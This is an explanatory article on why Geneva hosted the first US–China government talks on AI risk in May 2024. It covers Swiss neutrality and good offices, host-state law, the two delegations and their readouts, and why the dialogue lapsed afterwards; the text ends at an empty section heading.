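# Switzerland and Geneva as hosts of US–China talks on AI risk

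## Swiss neutrality, good offices and International Geneva

On 14 May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first talks between the two governments on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Geneva was an unsurprising choice, since Switzerland is neutral and belongs to no military alliance, and American and Soviet leaders had met in the city during the Cold War. No second round of this Geneva dialogue is known to have taken place. When the two governments took up the subject again in 2026, they met in their own countries, in New York, Washington and Shenzhen. The later meetings raise the question of what a neutral host gave them in 2024. The answer depends on what Swiss neutrality is, what Switzerland offers to governments in dispute, and what Geneva provides to visiting delegations.

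### Neutrality in law and in policy

*Geneva, an international role* (2026), a booklet for schoolteachers from the Fondation pour Genève, traces Swiss neutrality to the aftermath of the Battle of Marignano in 1515. Neutrality gained international recognition at the Congress of Vienna in 1815. The legal rules that now govern it date from the Hague Conventions of 1907, which Switzerland ratified in 1910.

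The law of neutrality applies when states are at war with one another. *Neutrality* (2026), published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), sets out the main duties. A neutral state must stay out of the fighting, give the warring parties no military support and not let them use its territory. It must also treat them equally with regard to private exports of military equipment. In return, the warring parties must respect the neutral state's borders. A neutral state cannot join an alliance such as NATO, whose members owe each other military help. The law of neutrality does not apply to civil wars or to military operations authorised by the UN Security Council.

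These duties are military and do not require Switzerland to stop or continue trading with a country at war. When the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 without a Security Council mandate, Switzerland closed its airspace to the warring parties, except for humanitarian flights, and banned exports of war materiel to them. Swiss private companies may otherwise trade with parties to a conflict, as Fondation pour Genève explains. After Russia's attack on Ukraine in February 2022, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, went further and adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia.

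The Neutrality Initiative, proposed by Swiss citizens, would have amended the constitution to ban sanctions against warring states unless the United Nations had adopted them first. Voters rejected it on 27 September 2026 by 70.15% to 29.85%, according to the FDFA. The government can therefore still decide whether to adopt such sanctions.

That choice belongs to neutrality policy, which covers what a neutral state does voluntarily, beyond its legal duties, to make its neutrality predictable and credible. The government can adjust this policy to circumstances, but it can also get it wrong, because other governments decide whether they find Swiss neutrality credible. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, suggested in Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026) that the sanctions on Russia may have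 alarmed Tehran, which had reason to worry about Iranian money frozen in Swiss accounts. Although the sanctions were lawful for a neutral state, they may have reduced trust in Switzerland.

The law of neutrality does not apply between the United States and China, because they are not at war. Any benefit the two governments gained from Swiss neutrality at their May 2024 talks must therefore have come from Switzerland's policy of neutrality, and the expectation that the host would not favour either of them.

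### Good offices, from a room to a mediator

"Good offices" is the diplomatic term for help that a third party gives to states or groups in dispute. According to FDFA's *Good offices* (2026), Switzerland offers such help when one or more of the parties ask for it, when Swiss expertise or reputation would add something, and when it serves Swiss interests. The forms of help can be ranked by how involved the host is.

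The most limited of Switzerland's good offices is providing a venue. In February 2026 American and Iranian delegations held two rounds of talks in Geneva, with Oman as mediator and Switzerland only as host. The talks failed, and on 28 February the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. In June American and Iranian negotiators returned to Switzerland, this time with Qatar and Pakistan mediating, as reported in Swissinfo's *Iran, US to pursue technical talks in Switzerland* (2026). Both times the host and the mediators were different countries, although outsiders tend to confuse the two roles. A host also has little influence over what the parties do after they leave.

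Switzerland also carries messages between governments, mostly as a "protecting power", a state that takes over some diplomatic or consular work for two countries that have fully or partly broken off relations. Swiss diplomats have represented American interests in Tehran since 1980, after Iranian militants took US embassy staff hostage and Washington cut ties. They handle consular matters and pass on high-level messages, and they helped with a prisoner exchange in 2020. Switzerland held eight protecting-power mandates as of February 2026. Its busiest period was the Second World War, when it held 219 mandates for 35 states, by Swissinfo's count. The United States and China do not need a protecting power, because they have embassies in each other's capitals and can deliver their own messages.

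The most involved form of good offices is mediation, in which Switzerland takes an active part in finding a solution. The FDFA distinguishes this from facilitation, in which Switzerland brings the parties together but stays out of their discussion. Its example of mediation is Mozambique, where civil war had flared up again in 2013. The government and the opposition asked for Swiss help in 2016, Switzerland mediated, and the two sides signed a peace agreement on 6 August 2019.

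The parties decide how large a role Switzerland plays, and they can also leave it out. Saudi Arabia and Iran restored relations in 2023 after mediation by China, with Oman and Iraq also involved. Switzerland had no part in the process, although it had served as protecting power for both countries during most of their break. Daniel Moeckli, who heads the Center for Security Studies at the university ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that single mediators rarely handle complex peace processes any more, though he still thought Swiss know-how in mediation was unmatched. That know-how is of limited use to the United States and China, which have not asked for a mediator.

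### What the host state provides

The *Convention sur les missions spéciales*, concluded in New York in 1969, sets rules for hosting talks between other states. It defines a "special mission" as a delegation that one government sends abroad for a particular task. Two such missions may meet in a third country only with that country's express consent. The host can attach conditions to its consent and can later withdraw it. It also states how far it will take on the duties of a receiving state towards the missions.

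Where the host accepts those duties in full, its officials may not enter a mission's premises without permission, and they may not search them. The mission's documents are off limits wherever they are. Delegates are immune from arrest and criminal prosecution in the host country, and they may communicate with their capital in code. The treaty also sets the order of precedence between delegations, which is alphabetical by the country names that the host's protocol service uses, unless the parties agree otherwise.

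Switzerland ratified the convention in 1977. Neither the United States nor China was on the Swiss government's list of parties in May 2022, so the legal basis for a meeting between them has to be mainly customary international law and Swiss legislation. The relevant statute is the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities and the Financial Subsidies* (2007), usually known as the Host State Act. It has been in force since 1 January 2008, and special missions are among the bodies that can benefit from it.

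For a visiting delegation the Act covers four practical matters:

- **Entry.** The government can exempt delegates from Swiss entry and residence requirements.
- **Immunity.** It can protect their persons, papers and premises, and shield them from legal proceedings.
- **Premises.** It can supply rooms, staff and equipment, or contribute money towards a conference.
- **Security.** It can instruct the police to do more than international law already requires, and it may compensate the cantons (the Swiss federal states) for the extra work.

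The Federal Council takes these decisions but may delegate short-term ones to the FDFA, so a meeting of a day or two need not wait for a cabinet session. None of these services depends on neutrality. Any state with competent police and a willing government could provide them, and members of military alliances also host sensitive talks. If Geneva has a practical advantage, it comes from how often Swiss officials do this work and from what is already in the city.

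### The size of International Geneva

"International Geneva" usually means the UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) based in and around the city. Official counts differ, and the table gives four: the overview in FDFA's *The Geneva ecosystem* (2026), the booklet by Fondation pour Genève, the cantonal survey in Office cantonal de la statistique's *Les organisations internationales (OI) établies à Genève* (2025), and FDFA figures from a news agency report in La Télé's *Genève internationale* (2026).

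| Source | Date of figures | International organisations | Missions of states | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDFA | February 2026 | 43 | 184 | 32,000 |
| Fondation pour Genève | 2026 | 42 | 186 | not given |
| Office cantonal de la statistique | March 2025 | 38 | not given | 33,285, including missions and consulates |
| La Télé | September 2026 | 29 | not given | just under 23,000, organisations only |

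Much of the spread probably comes from definitions. The canton counts 38 organisations with one of three kinds of legal agreement with Switzerland. Of these, 24 have a full headquarters agreement, including the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, three have a tax agreement, and 11 have an agreement on privileges and immunities. The last group includes the World Economic Forum, which suggests how broad the canton's definition is. The lowest figure in the table evidently reflects a narrower one. Estimates for NGOs vary even more, from around 400 in the FDFA's overview to about 750 in the Permanent Mission of Switzerland in Geneva's *Facts and figures about International Geneva*. The canton could find paid jobs in only 250 of the 497 NGOs on its own list.

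International organisations in Geneva employed 25,696 people in 2024, by one count that La Télé reported, and have since lost more than 2,800 posts. The losses followed funding cuts by the United States, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, and by other countries. The FDFA said the losses were smaller than it had feared. Geneva's diplomatic presence grew slightly over the same period, as three more states opened missions there.

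For a bilateral meeting, the missions probably matter more than the organisations. Nearly every government, including those of the United States and China, has a mission in Geneva, and a visiting delegation can use its own country's offices and staff there. A delegation also attracts less notice in Geneva than it would in a quieter town. The FDFA counts about 4,000 visits there a year by heads of state and government, ministers and other dignitaries.

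The FDFA alone spent almost CHF 2 billion on International Geneva over four years, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs* (2025). The government estimates that International Geneva contributes CHF 4 billion to Swiss economic output. In June 2025, with UN agencies short of money and other countries competing to host them, it announced a further package of CHF 269 million. This included a request to parliament for CHF 130.4 million for 2026 to 2029 and an interest-free loan of CHF 78 million, repayable over 50 years, to renovate buildings that international organisations use. Both chambers of parliament later approved CHF 122.6 million for 2026 to 2029, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland raises funding for International Geneva*.

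The June 2025 announcement also included a newer goal of the Swiss Federal Council, which wants Geneva to become a place where governments work out how to govern new technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Switzerland therefore has its own reasons for wanting AI talks in Geneva, whether or not the visiting governments need a neutral host.

### Tracks, readouts and export controls

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between government officials, and are the only kind in which a government can commit itself to anything. Track II talks are between private experts, such as scientists, think-tank researchers and retired officials, who can try out ideas that a serving diplomat could not safely raise but cannot bind anyone. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, with the officials often attending in a personal capacity. The Geneva dialogue counted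 as a first because it was a Track I meeting, whereas American and Chinese AI researchers could talk to each other without their governments.

Outsiders learn about closed Track I meetings mostly from readouts, which are summaries published by the governments involved. Each side normally writes its own, often only a few paragraphs long, for several audiences, including its own public and the other government. If both readouts mention a topic, the two sides very probably discussed it. If only one does, it shows what that government wanted on the record, but perhaps not much about how long the two sides discussed it. A topic missing from both may still have come up. Most of what anyone can say about US–China talks on AI is based on readouts.

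Export controls are the dispute most closely related to those talks. The US Commerce Department requires companies to obtain a licence before they sell certain advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. It introduced the first broad set of these rules in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. Washington defends the controls on national security grounds, because the chips that train commercial AI models can also be used for military ones. Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold back China's development. Because the controls are peacetime trade restrictions, the law of neutrality neither requires Switzerland to adopt them nor forbids it from doing so.

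## The Geneva dialogue of 14 May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their senior officials worked out the timing in Bangkok in January 2024 and in Beijing in April, and two delegations met in Geneva for one day on 14 May. Both governments published short accounts of the talks, but neither explained why they were held in Switzerland.

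### From Woodside to Beijing

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. At his press conference, Biden listed three results: renewed cooperation against the fentanyl trade, restored contact between the two armed forces, and a plan to bring experts together to discuss the risks and safety of AI (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023). He did not announce a ban on AI in nuclear warheads and other weapons, which The Washington Times (2024) later recalled had been rumoured before the summit.

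From the start, the US government described the agreed AI talks as being about risk, while the Chinese government described them more broadly. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives their purpose as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and making AI safer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists them among several areas for "dialogue and cooperation". Xi also named AI as one of the two countries' common interests. China already had a complaint to bring to the talks, as Xi had told Biden that US export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously hurting the country.

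Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, discussed the plan in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024, as one of many topics in more than 12 hours of talks. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting* (2024), they discussed the next steps towards holding an AI dialogue in the spring. In the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan’s Meeting* (2024), a US official gave reporters no date or place for it. The other two Woodside commitments were further along by then. The American chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had spoken to his Chinese counterpart by video in December, defence officials had held talks in early January, and a joint working group on drugs was about to start.

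*China, U.S. agree to boost cooperation in anti-drug, AI* (2024), an account of the Bangkok talks by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes the spring event as the "first meeting" of a "dialogue mechanism". This wording implies a series of meetings, whereas the American officials spoke only of a dialogue.

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing from 24 to 26 April. On the last day he told reporters that the first AI talks would take place "in the coming weeks", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’*. China's published list of five points of agreement from the visit included the first meeting of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024). Neither announcement included a venue. By Friday 10 May, when US officials briefed the American press, the two governments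 had chosen Geneva.

### What US officials expected

At that briefing, the officials tried to lower expectations. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024), they wanted no joint statement, were not aiming for any particular "deliverables" and ruled out joint research on advanced AI. They also said that US "technology protection policies", which include export controls, were "not up for negotiation". Instead, each delegation would describe the AI risks that worried it, how its government dealt with them at home and what it wanted from international rules. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the two sides would also compare what they meant by "risk" and "safety".

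Some of this caution was probably meant for other audiences. The officials said they had consulted American allies extensively beforehand, and that the talks were "fundamentally different" from US cooperation with like-minded countries. The day before the meeting, Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Reuters) that the Biden administration was also planning new measures to keep American AI models away from China and Russia. Even a small agreement with China could have looked like a concession on technology.

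Reports of the briefing differ on how much the delegations would say about military AI. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) lists AI's role in military and national security work among the planned topics. Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI* quotes an official who accused China of deploying AI in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and who said the US delegation would repeat its concerns. Breaking Defense, however, reports that officials grouped the talks with civilian efforts on AI safety, such as the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and did not mention the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, which some 53 countries had joined and China had not.

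Reporters pressed hardest on nuclear weapons. The United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any decision to use them, and the State Department had been urging China and Russia to do the same. In the Associated Press article *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called strict human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". When reporters asked whether the US delegation would make this a priority, an official said the two sides would probably discuss the full range of risks, but declined to "prejudge any specifics".

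In *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*, Capelouto (2024) inferred from answers like this that nuclear weapons were probably off the agenda. But the official had left the possibility open, and the US government had few other places to raise the subject. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* that China had not given a substantive response to three American proposals for reducing strategic risks, and had declined to schedule another arms control meeting after one in November 2023.

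### The delegations

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, as the White House had announced the day before the meeting. Several newspapers called the talks "high-level", but Breaking Defense described Chhabra and Center as mid-tier officials and noted that Center did not hold the rank of ambassador.

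Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, had a different kind of job. He was director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which handles relations with the United States. Less than three weeks earlier he had briefed the press on Blinken's visit to Beijing, according to CCTV+'s *China-Blinken Visit/Briefing* (2024). Officials from five other bodies joined him:

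- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also writes rules for chatbots
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission

The choice of leaders suggests that the American government treated the meeting as a discussion of technology and security, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry treated it first as a part of relations with Washington. But the rest of Yang's team covered research, industry and regulation, and with those ministries present, China could talk about developing AI as well as restraining it. Wang Yi directed the party office represented on Yang's team, and Chhabra came from Sullivan's NSC staff, so both men who had planned the dialogue in Bangkok had people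 from their offices in Geneva.

The Commerce Department's presence is harder to interpret because neither government said which part of the department attended. Its officials could have explained the export controls that the US side had refused to negotiate over, but the department also housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test advanced models.

Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. If the delegations discussed nuclear weapons or military AI, they apparently did so without the ministries that would have to carry out any promises on those subjects.

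### Seven hours in a hotel

The best public description of the day comes from The Japan Times (2024), which reported nine days later that about nine officials from each side had talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent catastrophes such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer, so the subject that US officials had declined to prejudge did come up, at least in general terms. But wanting to avoid accidental nuclear war is far from committing to human control, on which the two presidents did not make a statement until November 2024.

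According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese delegation also sought to reverse the tightening of US technology restrictions and proposed that the two countries consider joint AI research and development. American officials had ruled out both before they left Washington. Neither government's account of the day mentions the proposal for joint research, and the article gives no source for it, but it would fit Xi's description, at Woodside, of AI as a field for cooperation.

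### The two readouts

The governments published separate readouts on 15 May. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) is three paragraphs long. Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on its WeChat account, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it in full. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) also carried English versions. The talks did not come up at the Foreign Ministry's daily press briefing that day, according to an agency report in The Independent.

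| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern |
| People named | Chhabra and Center | Yang, Center and Chhabra |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development, in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
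| Principles | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should be people-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Continue building global consensus | UN as the main channel; a global framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions on China in AI |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

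The two governments' accounts overlap little. Both called the meeting constructive, traced it to the presidents' summit, and confirmed that the delegations had explained how they saw and handled AI risks. The only conclusion about AI itself presented as a joint view, that the technology brings opportunities as well as risks, appears only in the Chinese text. Geopolitechs summed up the outcome as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome".

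Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. In their Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, Keaten and Chan (2024) reported that Watson did not explain what kind of "misuse" she meant or who else was responsible. The complaints at the press briefing about Chinese military and security uses of AI are the best clue to what she meant. Keaten and Chan also mentioned China's digital surveillance system and some American lawmakers' worry that China might back political deepfakes, but they did not report that either came up in Geneva.

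The Chinese complaint was evidently about the export controls, and perhaps also about Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies. China took a "stern stance" in the Geopolitechs translation, a "firm stance" in Global Times and a "solemn position" in CGTN's version. All three translate a stock phrase that Chinese diplomats use for formal protests. The White House did not acknowledge the protest, which is consistent with its promise before the talks that it would not negotiate over these policies.

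The two sides were closer on the role of the UN than the table suggests, because the United States was willing to work through the UN, though it did not accept it as the main channel. The United States had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in March 2024, and one US official told reporters that the Americans had "negotiated very hard" with China over the text. The resolution's title contains both "safe, secure and trustworthy" and "sustainable development", expressions that Watson also used about Geneva. But Keaten and Chan observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States, and China-US Focus noted that American officials had put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China.

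Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, although The Japan Times reported that both delegations had raised the danger. The US government had no Chinese pledge to announce, and the Chinese government had little reason to advertise a request it had not granted. Neither readout gives a date for a second meeting, and both mention Switzerland only as the location.

### Switzerland's part

No public account identifies who proposed Geneva or why the other side accepted. The Associated Press, reporting from the city on the day of the talks, wrote that the reason for the choice was "not immediately clear". It noted that Geneva presents itself as a centre of diplomacy and that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency headed by an American whose predecessor was Chinese, was to hold its annual AI for Good conference there later that month. Nobody reported a link between the conference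 and the talks.

The two governments may have chosen Geneva because they preferred neutral ground for a formal first meeting. A third country would have spared both the appearance of having gone to the other for help, and Switzerland's neutrality would have made it easy to agree on. But they had managed without neutral ground during the preparations, which weakens this explanation. Woodside and Beijing were home ground for one side or the other, and Wang Yi was evidently prepared to discuss AI in Bangkok, the capital of a US treaty ally.

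Geneva's UN agencies could also have appealed to China, which wanted the UN to lead on AI, but the delegations met in a hotel and made little use of them. Practical reasons, such as both countries having missions in the city, seem at least as likely. None of this is evidence of the organisers' actual reasons, and a similarly strong case could be made for Vienna.

The hotel's name is not public, and neither is the name of whoever booked it or paid the bill. It is therefore unproven that Switzerland provided even a venue, the most limited of its good offices, since the two governments could have rented a conference room without its help. Swiss authorities must have let the delegates into the country, and they probably arranged some police protection. The Host State Act would have allowed the foreign ministry to handle such matters without any public decision.

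Swiss officials very probably did not take part in the talks. China's readout names three co-chairs and the bodies that attended, none of them Swiss, and the American list has no Swiss participants either. The Japan Times described only two delegations. A Swiss diplomat may have welcomed the visitors, but there is no record of it.

The Swiss government was also quiet in public, as far as press coverage shows. Swissinfo's report, adapted from a German-language text, relies on a US official and does not mention Swiss involvement. The Associated Press and Reuters did not quote anyone from the Swiss government. They may have missed a short notice on a ministry website, but the government clearly made no effort to publicise the meeting.

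Switzerland acted very differently in June 2021, when Biden met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Geneva. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, and the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, held their own talks with Biden. The Swiss Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research published an account of these talks, *Innovation, education, the economy and good offices*. Parmelin thanked those who had helped organise the summit and called for constructive dialogue between the major powers.

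Rank explains much of the contrast, since a Swiss president would not normally receive an acting special envoy. Discretion may explain some of the rest. Two days after the talks, a headline in The Geneva Observer, a local news outlet, called the meeting "discreet" (Mottaz, 2024, *A Discreet but Possibly Historic Geneva Meeting between the US and China*). A host that hopes for more such meetings has good reason not to talk about them. Swiss officials may therefore have done more than admit and protect the delegates, but Bern's silence leaves no evidence that they did.

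### First reactions

Hardly anyone claimed that the meeting had achieved much. Before the meeting, Jason Glassberg, co-founder of the American company Casaba Security, told the Associated Press to expect a get-to-know-you session with few concrete results, and the readouts confirmed his prediction. Analysts disagreed more about whether such a session was worth having.

Commentators quoted in Chinese state media were the most positive. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang 2024), published in China Daily, quoted Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington, who saw a genuine "constructiveness" in opening a channel that both countries would need for a long time. Chinese experts told Global Times that the dialogue could reduce misunderstandings, but they also wanted the United States to give up "technological protectionism", the one subject on which US officials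 had refused in advance to change their position.

Before the meeting, Capelouto quoted a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who thought China wanted to be seen as a responsible power with a leading role in international governance. If that was right, China got some of what it wanted by attending. The American side had less to gain from appearances, and some American observers doubted that it should attend for any reason other than to gain an advantage. Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, said in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) that "it's not about the meeting". For her, success meant that the United States and its allies would innovate faster than China and set the rules for AI.

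Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agreed in the school's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that the two governments had set low expectations, but he thought the meeting created a useful precedent at a tense time. He wanted them to discuss human control of nuclear weapons next. He considered this urgent because China's arsenal was growing quickly, from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 by early 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American arsenal. Harjani also doubted that officials could keep AI separate from the rest of the relationship, and he expected export controls to affect any future round.

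A June 2024 article in China-US Focus was less hopeful about what officials could agree on. It suggested that defence ministries might join later meetings, but considered a formal treaty unlikely. It questioned the value of a hotline for AI incidents because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked badly, and it said that parallel promises by the two governments would be hard to verify. It expected more progress on military AI from Track II meetings, where experts had already clarified terms and simulated crises together.

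Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, said on 6 June that the United States wanted to continue the Geneva dialogue. China-US Focus suggested that the two countries could discuss how each was aligning its most advanced AI systems with human values. Harjani had already warned that a new administration might suspend the talks altogether if Donald Trump won the US presidential election that November.

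## Why no second round followed

Three months after the Geneva dialogue, the two governments agreed in principle to hold a second round. By the end of 2025, they had not announced a date or place for it, and neither had reported that it had happened. The US administration in office in 2024 wanted more talks but failed to arrange them. Its successor showed little interest in them in 2025.

### The promise of August 2024

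Jake Sullivan began a three-day visit to China on 27 August 2024, the first by a US national security adviser in eight years. China made the clearest statement about a second round. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), Wang and Sullivan agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". Yang Tao, who had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, told reporters the same on 29 August. The English version of his briefing, in China Daily's *Foreign Ministry says important step taken with Sullivan visit* (2024), gives the timing as "in due course".

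The American record is vaguer. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Its *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) only lists AI among the Woodside commitments. Sullivan was more specific in Beijing, where he told reporters that the meetings covered "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). So both governments confirmed discussing a second round, but only the Chinese described it as agreed.

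Sullivan did not seem to regard a second round as urgent. At the same press conference, a reporter from the Chinese outlet The Paper asked what the Biden administration still hoped to achieve with China before January. Sullivan named the drug trade and military contacts, then turned to risks such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. He said there were "other issues as well", which could have included AI, but he did not mention it.

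The Chinese readout had paired the AI talks with a video call between the two countries' theatre commanders, who lead forces in a region. Contacts between these commanders had resumed by November, when both presidents welcomed them, but the AI talks had not resumed. In late September, the Chinese scholar Peng (2024) could still only repeat, in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, that the second round would come "at an appropriate time".

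### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never before said this jointly with the United States.

The newsletter Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two accounts together. Both mention international cooperation and using AI for good, but they differ mainly over AI's risks. In the American version, the presidents also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety, and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese version leaves out all three points. Both describe the earlier dialogue on AI as "candid and constructive", and neither mentions a second round.

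According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about the long-term risk of two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. When a reporter asked what had changed since China's recent refusal to join a similar declaration at a conference in Seoul, Sullivan said that was a question for the Chinese.

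Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China visibly departed from Moscow's position by agreeing. Agreement was therefore diplomatically difficult, even on a sentence that sounds obvious. The statement does not define human control or provide a way to check that either side maintains it.

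When reporters in Lima asked whether Trump would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan said he had no assurances of any kind.

### The silence of 2025

During the handover, Sullivan advised Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" about AI and did not seem particularly interested.

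US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2025 to negotiate over tariffs. Trade also dominated the American agenda before the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists the administration's immediate aims as a deal on the video app TikTok, access to Chinese minerals and magnets, and an end to China's boycott of American soybeans. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October, but their meeting did not revive the AI dialogue. Around the turn of the year, Sullivan was still urging the two governments "to get started".

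### What each side wanted

The most common explanation for the lapse, and the one best supported by testimony, is that the two delegations went to Geneva to discuss different things. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, that the Chinese officials dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic, and that the discussion soon turned to export controls.

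This is hard to reconcile with the briefing of 10 May 2024, at which US officials said they were not seeking any particular results. Perhaps they hoped for more than they admitted, or perhaps later accounts exaggerate the disappointment. The article does not name the four or give their nationalities, but it gives the American side. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Yang's briefing in August 2024, where he discussed the next round rather than the last one.

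Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He thought Xi and Wang Yi had sincerely authorised the talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. The Chinese government was more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in building the most powerful systems, so it saw losing control of such systems as a remote risk.

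Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that last point. He told the newspaper that China had fallen behind for lack of computing power, and that the heads of its leading AI laboratories openly complained about this. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegation raised export controls because access to chips was the topic it most wanted to discuss, not as a way to change the subject.

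Chinese experts had other reasons for caution. A former international lawyer who took part in several expert discussions in early 2024 wrote in Geopolitechs that Americans kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most of the Chinese participants were worried about their country's right to develop AI. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to follow binding rules on safety evaluations and on labelling AI output, whereas American companies had made voluntary promises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University still had a related objection in May 2026, in comments translated by the newsletter AI Safety in China. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone.

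The dispute over chips did not ease after Geneva. In August Wang urged Sullivan to end the "suppression" of Chinese technology, and Yang complained to reporters that American restrictions had become "limitless". Sullivan said that China took the same position in private as in public. In Lima Xi criticised the restrictions again, and Biden defended them. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that in 2024 the United States had rejected any exchange of "chips for safety", meaning looser export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer thought it should do so again.

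But different aims are not enough to explain why the talks stopped. The two governments also disagreed about Taiwan and Russia, yet discussed both repeatedly. China agreed to a second round in August knowing that the Americans would not negotiate over chips. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, says that Beijing at first gave the idea of discussing AI the "cold shoulder", partly because of export controls, but then realised that talking had little downside. The same reasoning would have favoured a second meeting. Sullivan's essay also describes the Geneva meeting more favourably than the four participants do. He concedes that it produced no significant results, but says that both sides identified critical risks that needed more work.

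More plausibly, the mismatch left neither side with a reason to hurry. China had no prospect of winning relief from export controls at another meeting, and the Americans could expect China to raise the controls again. This is an inference, since no participant has said so publicly.

### Who sat at the table

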